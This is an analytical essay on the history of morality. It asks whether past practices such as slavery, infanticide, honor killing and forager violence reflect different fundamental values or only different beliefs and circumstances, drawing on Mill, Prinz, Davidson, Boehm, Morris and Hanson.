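In all five cases, many of the victims (newborns, unfree suspects, old women living among their in-laws, daughters and birds) had little power to retaliate and depended on others for protection. This makes the entries for moral standing less certain than they look. People risk less when they harm someone without protectors, so the harm may reflect that incentive rather than their values. Better evidence of standing would come from how people treat the powerless when kindness requires little sacrifice and nobody is watching.

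The columns also overlap, because beliefs, circumstances and values affect one another. Four processes are responsible for much of the overlap.

### When a means becomes an end

People can acquire new fundamental values. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill gave the example of money, which people first want for what it will buy, since it is in itself no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". Yet many come to want money for its own sake, and their desire to have it may keep growing while their desire to spend it fades. Mill thought people could come to love virtue in the same way, after first valuing it because it brought pleasure or prevented pain.

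Mill also held that people desire nothing except happiness, and he tried to reconcile the two claims by calling money and virtue parts of a person's happiness. In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore called this a "naked and glaring contradiction". Moral historians don't need to settle the dispute, because a miser who wants money regardless of what it will buy has a different fundamental value from someone who wants it only to spend.

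In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport described many motives that persisted after the original reasons for them had gone. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea after becoming a rich banker. A mother who did not want her baby looks after him at first because she fears the neighbors and the law, and perhaps hopes he will support her in old age. She comes to love him, and stands by him even when he turns out to be a criminal who uses up her savings. Allport called the remaining bond between an adult motive and its origin "historical, not functional".

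An explanation based on circumstances can therefore be right about one generation and wrong about a later one. The preference for sons among some immigrants to Canada may be an example. If the grandchildren of people who needed sons now want them for no further reason, they have a fundamental value that their grandparents lacked, even though the difference began with circumstances.

A practice that outlives its purpose may also be only a habit. Allport cites an experiment in which rats trained to take a long path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. We wouldn't infer from this that they valued the long path. Mill observed that people keep doing out of habit what they no longer want for its own sake.

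One way to tell a value from a habit is to see what people will knowingly give up for it. Suppose a scandal would reduce a family's marriage prospects by 6 units, so the family will sacrifice up to 6 to prevent one. Later its daughters have good jobs and choose their own husbands, and a scandal would no longer harm the family. A family that cared only about the marriages will now sacrifice nothing. One acting from habit may carry on until someone points out the sacrifice. If a family would knowingly give up 4 units, and no other pressure explains it, the family has come to value chastity as an end, at about 4 units. Allport's example of a good workman meets this standard, because he refuses to do a slipshod job even when careful work loses him money.

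### Beliefs that suit the believer

People's beliefs about the facts may depend on what they want. Those who profit from a practice have a motive to believe whatever would justify it, and slavery is the clearest example.

Aristotle argued in *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. He thought they could follow reasoning but not reason for themselves, and were better off under a master. If this were true, slavery would resemble guardianship, and someone who gave slaves' interests full weight might support it.

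But Aristotle's own account contains evidence against the belief. He conceded that people's bodies and souls often did not match their roles as slaves or free men, and that capture in war could enslave people of the highest rank. He also reported that some of his contemporaries thought only law distinguished slaves from free people, and that slavery was therefore unjust. These critics lived in the same society and could observe the same slaves. Aristotle also had a practical reason for wanting slavery that did not depend on what slaves were like. He wrote that masters could do without slaves only if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves.

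Bernard Williams argues in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that few Greeks believed some people were natural slaves. They saw being captured and enslaved as a clear case of bad luck, and thought its victims had good reason to complain. Most regarded slavery as "not just, but necessary", because they could not imagine keeping their way of life without it, so they seldom asked whether it was just. On this account, the Greeks already had the moral ideas they needed to condemn slavery, and differed from modern critics mainly in their circumstances, or in what they thought their circumstances allowed.

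But calling something necessary can hide a judgment about whose interests count more. Williams means that slavery was necessary for the political and cultural life free Greeks enjoyed, not for survival. A Greek who gave a slave's freedom as much weight as a citizen's might have decided that free people should give up some of that life. Most Greeks did not seriously consider this, which suggests that slaves' interests counted for less, even among people who admitted that slaves were unlucky.

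Modern slaveholders faced critics who had long questioned whether slavery was just. Williams notes that slavery's defenders needed new arguments, which they drew from scripture and systematic racism. When a theory gains support because a profitable practice is under attack, the profit probably helps explain why people believe the theory. Explaining the practice by the theory then gets the causes partly backwards. The planter's indifference to his slaves helped produce his belief that they were inferior, and that belief then made his indifference look reasonable.

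Even if people sincerely believed the theory, it would not be enough to justify slavery. Jesse Prinz, in *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response* (2011), asks why, if inferiority justified enslaving people, nobody now thinks it acceptable to enslave people with low IQs. A defender of slavery needs a further premise, either that slavery benefits the slave or that an inferior person's interests count for less. The first is a factual claim, and slaveholders' need to use force to keep slaves from leaving is strong evidence against it. The second is a judgment about moral standing.

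People can sincerely hold a belief that serves their interests. A planter's grandchild who has heard the theory from every teacher and preacher may simply be mistaken, and might change his mind if he saw good evidence. One can estimate the effect of interest by comparing people who have the same evidence but different stakes. If slave owners are far more confident of the theory than neighbors who own no slaves, their interest probably accounts for part of the gap. The same comparison would help in the case of Sukuma families in Tanzania, who may find it easier to believe that an old woman is a witch when they can no longer afford to feed her.

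### Who counts and who exists

Moral standing depends on beliefs as well as values, because people can't give standing to someone they don't think exists. Gwern uses this point against the popular idea that moral concern has steadily expanded from the family to the nation, humanity and animals. Ancient Greeks gave enormous weight to the wishes of gods. When a messenger reported that the god Pan had complained to him about neglected sacrifices, the messenger's city listened respectfully and corrected the neglect. Modern legislators don't consider Pan because they don't believe he exists, not because they have decided that his interests matter less.

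By that reasoning, the loss of the gods is a change of belief, not of values. But then some of the celebrated expansions of moral concern may be changes of belief too. If Europeans came to oppose slavery only because they stopped believing in racial inferiority, they changed their minds about a fact, just as they did when they stopped believing in Pan. Anyone who counts the inclusion of slaves as a change of values and the exclusion of gods as a change of belief needs to show that the two cases differ. They may well differ, since Pan has no interests if he doesn't exist, whereas the belief in inferiority could justify slavery only with a further judgment about whose interests mattered.

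The case of the dead is harder to classify than that of the gods, because everyone agrees that their great-grandparents existed and had wishes. Families once fed their ancestors, tended their graves and kept land in trust for them. Gwern points out that many people today can't name their great-grandparents and that courts often disregard what the dead wanted done with their money. Changed factual beliefs may explain some of this, because people who think the dead can be hungry or offended have a reason to feed them. But two people who both think death is the end can still disagree about whether promises to the dead are binding.

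The fetus raises a similar problem. Gwern observes that anyone who accepts that a fetus is human must count abortion as an enormous exclusion from moral concern, while anyone who rejects this sees none. The word "human" combines a factual claim with a claim about moral standing, as it did in Ragsdale's account of the abortion dispute. To separate the two, an interviewer would have to ask narrower questions instead, such as whether the fetus feels pain or has a soul that will survive its death. Any remaining disagreement among people who gave the same answers would be about standing. Some people may be unable to separate the two claims, because for them having a soul simply is what makes someone matter.

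Losing a belief can also change values that never depended on it, by weakening trust in the authorities who taught both. The economist Robin Hanson lists this among sixteen possible causes of modern changes in values in *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, a post on Overcoming Bias. People who caught traditional authorities in factual errors came to doubt their moral teaching as well. A parishioner who decides that his priest is wrong about the age of the earth may stop listening to him about divorce, though the two questions are unrelated. In Hanson's polls, the top-ranked cause was that traditional values had become mixed up with supernatural beliefs that people later doubted. The rankings reflect only his respondents' opinions, and Hanson says polls of historians would have been better.

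### Restraint that costs little

A safe society can spare people whom a threatened society would kill. Gwern's example is treason. In the American Revolution, Benedict Arnold tried to hand the British the fort at West Point, which could have opened New York to occupation. No modern traitor could do comparable damage to the United States, because it has friendly neighbors, an ocean on either side and the world's most powerful military. The one grave danger it has faced since the Second World War is nuclear war, and it executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for nuclear espionage.

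Suppose that executing a traitor does 10 units more harm than imprisoning him, and reduces the chance of another betrayal by two percentage points. If another betrayal could lose the war, and people count that as 2,000 units of harm, the execution prevents an expected 40 units. If another betrayal would do only 50 units of harm, the execution prevents an expected 1 unit. A government with constant values will execute the traitor in the first situation and imprison him in the second.

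Gwern suspects that American restraint would disappear under a serious threat, citing assassination and torture in the War on Terror. But he also thinks that terrorism was never a serious threat. If so, Americans were responding to perceived danger or wanted revenge. The example shows that their restraint was weaker than many had supposed, but not that safety alone had sustained it.

Restraint that people practice because it carries little risk may also become a value. People who have grown up without executions may come to find them repugnant, as the mother in Allport's example came to love her child, and then refuse to bring them back when the danger returns. We can't tell during a long peace whether this has happened, because someone who spares traitors on principle and someone who spares them because they are harmless will act alike until a dangerous traitor appears.

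### How abstractly to describe a value

Whether two societies share a value also depends on how an observer describes it. A forager who kills a newborn to save an older child, a father who kills his daughter to restore the family's name, and a modern parent who buys life insurance are all protecting the family. If we accept that description, they share a value. If the observer describes the father's value as killing daughters who meet men in secret, hardly any modern parent shares it. An observer could find agreement or disagreement almost anywhere by choosing how broadly to describe each value.

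Prinz shows how an abstract description can lose its content. In *Is Morality Innate?*, he considers whether every society prohibits harm. Since societies have permitted war, torture, beatings and painful initiations, the supposed universal rule would have to be "Harm when and only when the pros outweigh the cons." He argues that this rule is empty because it applies equally well to any act. Adding that harm is wrong unless there is an overriding reason doesn't help if any reason can count as overriding.

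But a presumption against harm can have content even without a complete list of exceptions. People usually expect a man to explain why he hit his neighbor, but not why he greeted him. If a society demands reasons for harm, and its members stop harming someone when the reason disappears, the presumption predicts something about their behavior. It may protect only members of the group, though. Prinz describes how the Ilongot of the Philippines did not consider a boy a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from another village. Women cheered when he returned, which a presumption against harming anyone would not predict.

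A reasonable rule is to describe a value as generally as possible while still predicting what people will do when conditions change, given their beliefs and options. The table applies this rule to a father who has killed a daughter over an affair that became public, and shows what three descriptions of his value imply about how he would treat another daughter in the same position.

| Description | If the affair stays secret | If neighbors come to despise families that kill |
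|---|---|---|
| He protects his family | Unclear | Unclear |
| He protects his family's name | He spares her | He spares her |
| He punishes unchastity | He kills her | He kills her |

"He protects his family" fits whatever he does, so it can't show that he shares a value with parents elsewhere. The other two descriptions lead to opposite predictions, so evidence can decide between them. If he spares a daughter whose affair stays secret, he is probably concerned about his reputation. In that case, a modern politician who hides a scandal may share his concern, although the two differ greatly in what they will do to protect their reputations.

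The rule also excludes descriptions that are too concrete. "She kills newborns" implies that a forager will keep killing them even when she has safe milk and all her babies are healthy. If she stops, that description has failed, and "she wants as many of her children as possible to survive" fits her behavior better, unless she also kills babies who would not endanger her other children.

Hanson proposes an even more general value in *Old Folks See Culture Change*, on Overcoming Bias. He starts from standard decision theory, in which, as he understands it, people change their beliefs but not their basic preferences. On that view, the apparent changes of value he has seen in his lifetime, such as the decline of patriotism and the acceptance of homosexuality, must be changes in how people pursue a deeper, constant value. He suggests that this value might be the respect of one's associates.

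If an observer may add real or imagined associates until any behavior fits, this proposal can explain every moral change without a change in fundamental values. A stricter version predicts that people will drop a value soon after the people they admire do. That may often be true, but Allport's mother keeps supporting her son when the neighbors criticize her, and his workman keeps to his standards when nobody praises him. A desire for respect might explain how they acquired their values, but not why they keep them when doing so earns them no respect.

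Prediction can't settle every case. A historian can't observe what people in the thirteenth century would have done with better jails, and two descriptions may agree about every situation that occurred, in which case the evidence doesn't distinguish them. An observer can also make any description fit past behavior by adding exceptions, so a description should have to predict cases the observer didn't use to write it. The rule is still better than choosing whichever level of description produces the preferred answer, because either "they share our value" or "they don't" could turn out to be wrong.

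### Whether understanding requires agreement

Some philosophers think that interpreters must find a great deal of agreement between themselves and anyone they can understand. An interpreter who meets a stranger and doesn't know his language has to work out what the stranger means, believes and wants all together, since each is evidence about the others. Suppose the stranger leaves a sick baby beside a river and says something. He may want the baby to die, or he may believe that a river spirit will heal it. His words could show which is true, but the interpreter can't translate them without assuming something about what he thinks and wants.

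The *principle of charity* is the assumption that a speaker is mostly sensible by the interpreter's own standards. Donald Davidson defended it in *The Problem of Objectivity* by arguing that any one of a person's beliefs may be false, but not most of them together. To think that you see a snake, for example, you must already know roughly what a snake is, such as that it has no legs. Someone who was wrong about everything to do with snakes would not be having thoughts about snakes at all. In *Expressing Evaluations*, Davidson extended this approach to wants and moral attitudes, and concluded that they too have an element that people share.

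In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) stated a version of the principle of charity that bears directly on moral history. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Under Lewis's principle, there should be one system of basic values that produces roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. The interpreter should therefore attribute differences between Karl's desires and ours mainly to differences in belief.

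If historians adopted this principle strictly, they would find shared fundamental values in every society because they had assumed them. Lewis intended it more loosely and stressed the word "approximately", because training can change a person's basic values as well as their beliefs. Karl, for example, may have learned to like raw eel. Lewis also required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If Karl walks past a drowning stranger, charity supports the explanation that he thinks he can't swim well enough to help. If he then dives in after his hat, that counts against the explanation.

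The agreement needed to interpret someone also does not have to cover the disputed matters. Davidson's examples of practical reasoning include the thought that sharp knives are better than dull ones. To understand a father who kills for honor, an outsider must share many such judgments with him, including that disgrace is unpleasant and that death is a serious loss. But the outsider could share nearly all of the father's value judgments and still disagree with him about how to weigh disgrace against a daughter's life.

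Other philosophers reject even the general requirement. Colin McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if Davidson were right, traditional doubts about whether the external world exists could not arise, which he thinks is absurd. McGinn would work out people's beliefs from what they perceive, without assuming that most of those beliefs are true.

Charity is therefore useful as a starting point but can't serve as evidence that values are shared. It gives an observer a reason to do what Brandt did with the Hopi, which was to look for an unfamiliar belief or hardship before calling people callous. If the observer finds one, it has to pass the same tests as any other explanation. Duncker's claim that meaning and value always vary together goes wrong here because it treats a sensible starting point as a guarantee of what the observer will find.

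### Prinz's case for real variation

Prinz calls it "spectacularly implausible" that differences in belief and circumstance explain all moral differences. His first reason is that these differences rarely justify the practices. He applies this argument to slavery and to infanticide among the Inuit. If life in the tundra justified killing a newborn, he asks, why do people donate to Oxfam instead of killing destitute children around the world?

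The argument works better for slavery than for infanticide. An Oxfam donor can help a destitute child without starving their own, but an Inuit mother with too little milk might not have been able to feed both of her children. The donor's generosity therefore doesn't show what the donor would do in her place. Prinz assumes that modern values would forbid the killing even in the tundra, but that is part of what he has to show.

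Prinz's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that differences in circumstances "help to explain why values end up being so different." Scarcity may lead parents to adopt a practice, and their children may grow up approving of it. Prinz thinks this happens through emotion. Parents threaten, scold and withdraw affection long before a child can follow an argument, and the child comes to feel anger or shame at whatever the parents punish. If he is right, the feeling would not disappear as soon as the scarcity did.

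Prinz also points to the range of customs societies have accepted. He cites the anthropologist Peggy Reeves Sanday, who found evidence of cannibalism in 34 percent of the cultures in one sample. He also cites studies in which more than 80 percent of societies permitted polygamy. These figures show that practices vary, but not why. People have eaten human flesh to survive famine, to honor dead relatives and to humiliate enemies, and only some of those reasons suggest values unlike ours.

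Roman blood sports are stronger evidence. Thousands of spectators went to watch men fight to the death as entertainment, and no shortage forced them to go. They could see the men suffer. Like the Hopi elders, they seem to have known about the pain and given it little weight. But many of the men in the arena were slaves or convicts, and a spectator who thought a convict deserved to die there may have differed from modern people about punishment as well as cruelty. The spectators' reaction to volunteers would be more revealing, since nobody could think a volunteer was being punished.

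Prinz's remaining argument is about how moral disagreements end. He says that scientists tend to agree once they have better instruments, whereas societies usually come to agree on moral questions because one has dominated the other. He attributes the end of Western slavery to the industrial revolution and its wage-based economy, and notes that slavery became more common after the Enlightenment, when science was improving. This counts against the idea that better information alone ended slavery. But Prinz doesn't defend his economic explanation, and Appiah offers a serious rival to it, that reformers changed what people thought honorable.

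Prinz grants that Hitler acted partly on false beliefs, such as those of "scientific" racism, but he claims that such beliefs can't explain everything. The way a practice ends often leaves it uncertain whether he is right. He cites missionary campaigns against cannibalism as an example of domination, but missionaries brought new beliefs as well as new values, so the end of cannibalism doesn't show which of the two changed.

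## How far Paleolithic morality was from ours

The Paleolithic, or Old Stone Age, ended about 12,000 years ago, thousands of years before writing was invented, so no one from the period left a written account of what they thought was right or wrong. Any claim about Paleolithic morality is an inference from archaeological remains or from foragers who lived much later.

### Bones and graves

Some skeletons are evidence of care. A Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave, in Iraqi Kurdistan, had lost the use of one arm and probably the sight of one eye many years before he died. He could hardly have lived so long unless other people fed or protected him. His bones don't show whether they did so out of affection or because he was useful to them, for example because he might have known where to find water.

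At Sungir, in Russia, people buried two children about 34,000 years ago with thousands of ivory beads, which must have taken months to carve. The mourners may have treasured these children, or they may have been honoring a powerful family, in which case not everyone in the Paleolithic was equal. We also can't tell from the grave how the same people treated newborns when food was scarce, because a baby abandoned in the snow would leave no trace for archaeologists to find.

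Other skeletons are evidence of killing. At Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery on the Nile in Sudan that is more than 13,000 years old, about two-thirds of the dead had injuries, many of them from spears or arrows. But the injuries don't show whether the attackers' companions praised them or were ashamed of them.

Bones are more informative about work. *Review Foragers Farmers and Fossil Fuels*, a essay on the forum LessWrong about a book by the historian Ian Morris, reports that in Syria by 7000 BC, both men and women carried heavy loads, but only women had arthritis from kneeling, probably to grind grain. So these early farmers divided their labor by sex, though the bones don't show whether the women thought this was fair.

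### Later foragers as a guide

Recent foragers can explain their customs, but we can't assume that Paleolithic people had the same ones. Foragers have had as many generations as anyone else to change their customs, and most have traded or fought with farmers. They also live mainly in places that farmers did not want, whereas Paleolithic people could live in the river valleys and on the rich coasts that farmers later took. Foragers in the Pacific Northwest, who caught enough salmon to store, had hereditary nobles and kept slaves. Some Paleolithic people with as much food may have lived more like these foragers than like the !Kung.

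Recent foragers also differ greatly from one another. The Aché killed many of their children and the !Kung very few. No evidence from the Paleolithic shows whether most ancient bands resembled the Aché, the !Kung, or neither.

Christopher Boehm, the anthropologist who found lethal retaliation widespread among foragers, tried to reduce these problems by comparing many peoples and keeping those most like our ancestors. The Wilson Quarterly's *Noble Savages* reports that he spent ten years reviewing all 339 forager cultures that ethnographers had described. He judged 150 of them representative and began by studying 50 in detail.

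If all 50 shared a custom and were a random sample of ancient bands, one could be about 95 percent confident that at least 94 percent of ancient bands had the custom too. But the 50 are recent peoples, and some of them borrowed customs from one another. The choice of the 150 also matters. If a people has to be mobile and live without stored food to count as representative, peoples with nobles and slaves will mostly be excluded, so finding equality among the rest is less surprising. Boehm limits his own claim to bands that kept moving.

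Boehm argues that people in such bands were equal because they worked to stay equal. When a man tried to dominate the others, they united against him, which Boehm calls a reverse dominance hierarchy. They might begin by mocking him and, if he persisted, they might kill him. Even in the smallest band, Boehm writes, "the price of deviance can be assassination". *The Moral Consequences of Social Selection* proposes that past foragers used capital punishment mainly against selfish bullies. Over many generations this could have changed human nature, because men who could not control themselves would have left fewer children.

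How often bands executed bullies is uncertain. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* links punishment through loss of reputation to equality and a lack of stored food, but execution to social stratification. Boehm could reply that a band rarely has to kill anyone if everybody knows that it might. A more damaging objection is that foragers seldom punish as a group, and that people who quarrel settle the matter themselves, most often by avoiding each other. If a man kills a bully who wronged him, an ethnographer could describe the killing as an execution or as revenge. It is evidence of a shared judgment only if the others agreed to it beforehand or defended it afterward, and ethnographers often heard about such killings years later from the people who had reason to defend them.

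### Three distances

How far Paleolithic morality was from ours depends on whether we compare practices, derived judgments or fundamental values. The table compares a mobile band like those Boehm describes with a rich modern country, and its entries are rough judgments.

| Situation | Distance between practices | Distance between derived judgments | Distance between fundamental values |
|---|---|---|---|
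| A hunter kills a large animal | Large: he shares it with the whole band | Moderate: keeping it would be shameful | Small |
| A man terrorizes his neighbors | Large: they may kill him | Moderate: both societies think someone must stop him | Small |
| A baby is born in a hungry year | Large: the parents may kill it | Large, until the modern judge imagines the hunger | Small about survival, larger about the baby's standing |
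| A stranger appears | Large: someone may attack him | Large | Unknown: the attacker may be afraid or may not care |
| A man beats his wife | Small: she can leave him | Small: few people blame her | Unknown |

Meat sharing shows how a large difference between Paleolithic morality and ours can shrink once we account for circumstances. Suppose a hunter succeeds on one day in five. If he eats only what he kills and can't store it, he has no fresh meat on 80 percent of days. If eight such hunters share everything, they have none on only about 17 percent of days. A modern worker with wages and a freezer gains almost nothing by giving half a roast to seven neighbors. Instead, he pays taxes and insurance premiums, which protect him and others against bad luck much as sharing meat did.

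Some distance remains. According to the LessWrong review, foragers consider material inequality wrong in itself, while people in industrial societies tolerate a good deal of it. If foragers still objected to a rich neighbor once they all had freezers to store food, they would value equality more than most modern people do. If they stopped objecting, their earlier objections would be explained by the lack of storage.

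In the bully's case, most of the difference between Paleolithic morality and ours comes from circumstances. A band has no police or jail, so its members can only endure him, move away from him or kill him. Any remaining difference lies in how much danger he had to pose before they would kill him, and we have no records of that threshold from the Paleolithic.

The last row of the table shows that similar practices can reflect different values. Among many foragers, an abused wife can leave her husband with little fuss. A modern court would also let her leave, but on the principle that husbands and wives are equals, whereas the band may just have no property to divide and no interest in who lives with whom. Morris quotes an Ona forager from Tierra del Fuego who said that "the men are all captains and the women are sailors", and a people could believe this and still let wives leave.

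### Sixty societies that approve of cooperation

The best evidence that Paleolithic people's fundamental values were close to ours comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), in which Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographies of 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others already possess. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favorable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he feared nobody.

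Not every ethnography mentioned all seven, and the ethnographers were mostly outsiders who may have noticed mainly what they already considered moral. Still, if human groups invented their values freely, we would expect a few of the 60 societies to despise people who help their relatives. Since the societies are spread around the world, the simplest explanation is that these values are old or that living in groups produces them. Either would make it likely that Paleolithic people held them too.

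But the researchers asked only whether people call each behavior good, not how much it matters when it conflicts with another. Suppose a chief gives a valuable post to his nephew over a more deserving stranger. One society praises him for helping his family, and another calls the choice corrupt. Both approve of loyalty to relatives and of fairness, so the study would count them as agreeing. Similarly, members of Boehm's bands may well have approved both of deferring to a wise elder and of killing a man who demanded deference, and a survey of what people call good can't show how much authority they would accept.

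The study also did not test whom people believed they owed moral treatment. A society could hold all seven values and give no moral standing to strangers, slaves or newborns. A man who raids the next valley to feed his children is both helping his group and being brave. The Ilongot women who cheered a boy for taking a head were praising courage, so the study would have counted their cheers as further agreement that courage is good.

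### Energy and values

Ian Morris begins *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* with an old man he saw in the Greek village of Assiros in 1982. The man was riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. A student asked him why she wasn't riding, and he answered that she didn't have a donkey. Unless the man was ill or joking, he gave his wife's comfort less weight than his own. Poverty doesn't explain the scene, since a couple with one donkey can put the sack on it or take turns riding.

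Morris thinks the man had the values of a farming society, and that he himself was surprised because he came from a society that burns fossil fuels. He distinguishes three systems of values and compares them only on hierarchy and violence. Foragers prefer equality to most kinds of hierarchy and are quite tolerant of violence. Farmers prefer hierarchy and are less tolerant of violence. Fossil-fuel users prefer most kinds of equality and are very intolerant of violence. A forager uses roughly 5,000 kilocalories a day, counting food and fuel, and a person in a rich industrial country uses about 120,000.

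Morris thinks these values spread because they helped societies succeed. Farming societies need irrigation, roads and armies, and those whose members obeyed got more of all three and conquered or outgrew the rest. Industrial societies do better when talented people can rise and ordinary people have money to spend.

The LessWrong review gives the share of people who die by violence as perhaps 10 percent among foragers, 5 percent among farmers and 0.7 percent today. Anthropologists recognized the high rate among foragers only around the 1990s, and they could easily have missed it because killings in any one band are infrequent. If three people in a hundred die each year and one death in ten is a killing, a band of fifty will have a killing about once in seven years, and an anthropologist who stays for two years has about a three in four chance of seeing none.

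A higher rate of killing doesn't show that people minded it less, though. In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris himself attributes most of the decline to governments that "scare their people straight". A ruler who wants taxes changes people's incentives by threatening to destroy anyone who burns down a neighbor's farm, and fewer farms burn. Similarly, when more people got the vote as industry grew in nineteenth-century Britain, Morris denies that the English had "changed their fundamental moral character" and says that the new sources of energy rewarded different behavior.

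His peasants are a harder case, because they seem to have sincerely believed in hierarchy. Twentieth-century anthropologists regularly found that villagers thought of respect for authority as part of being a good person. Some of this respect derived from other beliefs. Russians had a saying that the tsar was good but the nobles were bad, and rebels elsewhere usually claimed that the king had lost the favor of heaven, not that there should be no king. People who think a god chose their ruler can obey him for the same reason they obey the god. But some peasants probably felt ashamed to disobey a lord even when they knew he was a scoundrel, which means they valued obedience for its own sake.

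In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, Morris allows for a universal core of moral concerns but finds "enormous differences" in what people have taken fairness and justice to mean. Much of his theory could therefore be true even if fundamental values have differed little. A forager who thinks fairness requires equal shares and a farmer who thinks it requires each rank to do its duty can both care about fairness. They may still differ in how much weight they give it or in who they think has moral standing, and calling both views "fairness" would hide those differences.

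### Objections to Morris

In her reply in Morris's book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes "positive values", which a society upholds, from "real moral values", which people ought to hold. Morris sees no use for the distinction. He recognizes only the values that evolution gave us and the forms they take in particular societies. Korsgaard's point limits what his evidence can establish. If belief in kings helped farmers survive, that explains why farmers believed in kings, but it doesn't show whether kings deserved their reverence. The distinction also helps describe the farmers themselves, who revered their king because they thought he was entitled to it, not because reverence improved the harvest.

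Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, raises a related objection to Morris's suggestion that people choosing the rules of a farming society without knowing their own place in it would accept hierarchy. Ranalli argues that this confuses the kind of society that wins with the kind one would want to join, since a society like ancient Rome may last for centuries without that doing much for its slaves.

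Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, questioned how well past values can be measured in his reply to Morris, *But What Was It Really Like? The Limitations of Measuring Historical Values*. The difficulty is serious even for periods with writing. In Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, one of the most literate ancient societies, perhaps one person in ten could read, and the educated seldom wrote down what peasants thought. For most farmers in history, as for foragers, Morris has to rely on archaeology and the work of much later anthropologists.

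Language models trained on old text have the same limit, because they can't represent people who never wrote. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, using texts from 1221 onward that were almost all in English. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either a current model or one trained only on text from before 1930. Those who talked to the pre-1930 model became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. Yakura and colleagues caution that such conversations don't establish what people of the period believed.

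Morris invited critics to test his theory on values other than hierarchy and violence, since he expected most of those values to show similar patterns. One test is the treatment of animals. India and southern China have similar climates and crops, yet for centuries far more Indians than Chinese have refused to eat meat. Religion, not energy supply, can explain this difference. Ranalli adds that Morris leaves out herders, who valued toughness and honor and became the ruling class over farmers in Egypt, China, India and elsewhere. A farming society could therefore contain two sets of values, one for the warriors and another for the farmers. Merchant cities such as Athens and Venice had fairly modern values long before coal. Ranalli thinks trade made them tolerant because it rewarded initiative and needed reliable law, and concludes that social organization matters more than the amount of energy.

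Ranalli also finds continuity across Morris's three ages. Foragers often had both security and autonomy. Farmers gave up autonomy for a secure harvest and a lord's protection, while aristocrats risked their safety for independence. All of them seem to have cared about both. Farmers may have given security more weight than aristocrats did, or they may only have been at greater risk of going hungry.

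### Whether values changed before or after farming

If Morris is right about selection, values can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one village in ten values obedience, and obedient villages multiply 1 percent faster per generation than the others. After 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, 86 percent of villages will value obedience, even if every child keeps its parents' values. But after eight generations, roughly the time since the industrial revolution began, the share will have risen only from 10 to 11 percent. Selection this weak could have produced farmers' values but not modern ones. People in the last two centuries must have been copying successful neighbors, responding to new incentives or listening to arguments.

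Writers on artificial intelligence compare us with foragers because they wonder whether later generations, or the machines themselves, will share our values. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that the shift to farming was to a significant degree a cause of people becoming less egalitarian and more favorable to slavery, rather than a result of it. If so, foragers could have kept their values and still been unable to prevent a world they would have disliked. The LessWrong review imagines modern people in the same position, watching competitors with fewer scruples and better technology take over everything outside their walls. Other writers find the comparison more reassuring, arguing that an anthropologist observing people 100,000 years ago could have predicted that their descendants would still have empathy, love their children and want revenge. Garfinkel thinks machines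 may differ, since human biology biases people toward certain values and an AI system need not share those biases.

### Back toward the foragers

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that modern people have been returning to forager values. He argues that people learned the obedience, strict marriage and hard work that farming required, but as they grew richer, they became freer to do what felt more natural. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he tested this by asking three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and classify each as a move toward forager or farmer ways. Excluding changes the models couldn't classify, 37 percent were toward forager ways from 1400 to 1726, 59 percent from 1726 to 1826, 65 percent from 1826 to 1926, and 89 percent since 1926.

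The last figure fits the theory well, but the method is weak. Language models learn what foragers are like from texts that include Hanson's and Morris's own, so they may have been matching modern changes to a familiar picture of easygoing, egalitarian bands. The percentages also reflect only the number of changes, not their size. People in rich countries resemble foragers in disliking bosses and being relaxed about premarital sex, but on violence, including how they settle feuds, they have moved further from foragers than farmers ever did.

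Hanson's explanation implies that the third distance was always small. If people reverted as soon as they were rich enough, they must have kept their forager inclinations through ten thousand years of farming, and wealth only made it easier to act on them. Yet he also thinks that deep values have been changing alarmingly fast. In Overcoming Bias, he notes that Americans won't give up feet and inches, even though most analysts favor the metric system, yet they drop old values and copy new ones with hardly any deliberation. During his life, parents have started giving each child far more attention, people have started marrying after establishing a career instead of before, and elites around the world have merged into a single culture. He thinks nobody chose these changes in advance or checked them afterward.

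The two claims can both be true, because a society that no longer fears conquest or famine may drift toward old inclinations in some matters and toward something new in others. Long preparation for a career and a worldwide elite, for example, are hard to describe as a return to forager life. A lasting loss of wealth would help to separate the explanations. If wealth only allowed people to act on forager feelings they already had, poverty should bring back obedience and strict marriage. But if people have acquired new values, those should persist for at least a generation or two after the wealth is gone.

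### Who has dropped out

Paleolithic people cared about some beings that we care about less, since moral concern has shrunk in some ways as well as expanded. Gwern points out that gods and ancestors have lost standing since then. In ancient Greece and Rome, a family that sold its land to a stranger would have abandoned the ancestors buried there. Europeans later ground up Egyptian mummies to make brown paint.

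Nobody knows whether Paleolithic people thought the dead had wishes. The beads buried with the children at Sungir would make sense if the mourners expected the children to need them, but people also put flowers on coffins without expecting the dead to use them. Ethnographers have found peoples in the Amazon, New Guinea and Micronesia who consider ancestors and spirits part of their community. If ancient bands did the same, their circle of concern was smaller than ours in some ways and larger in others, so we couldn't measure how far their morality was from ours by the size of the circle alone.

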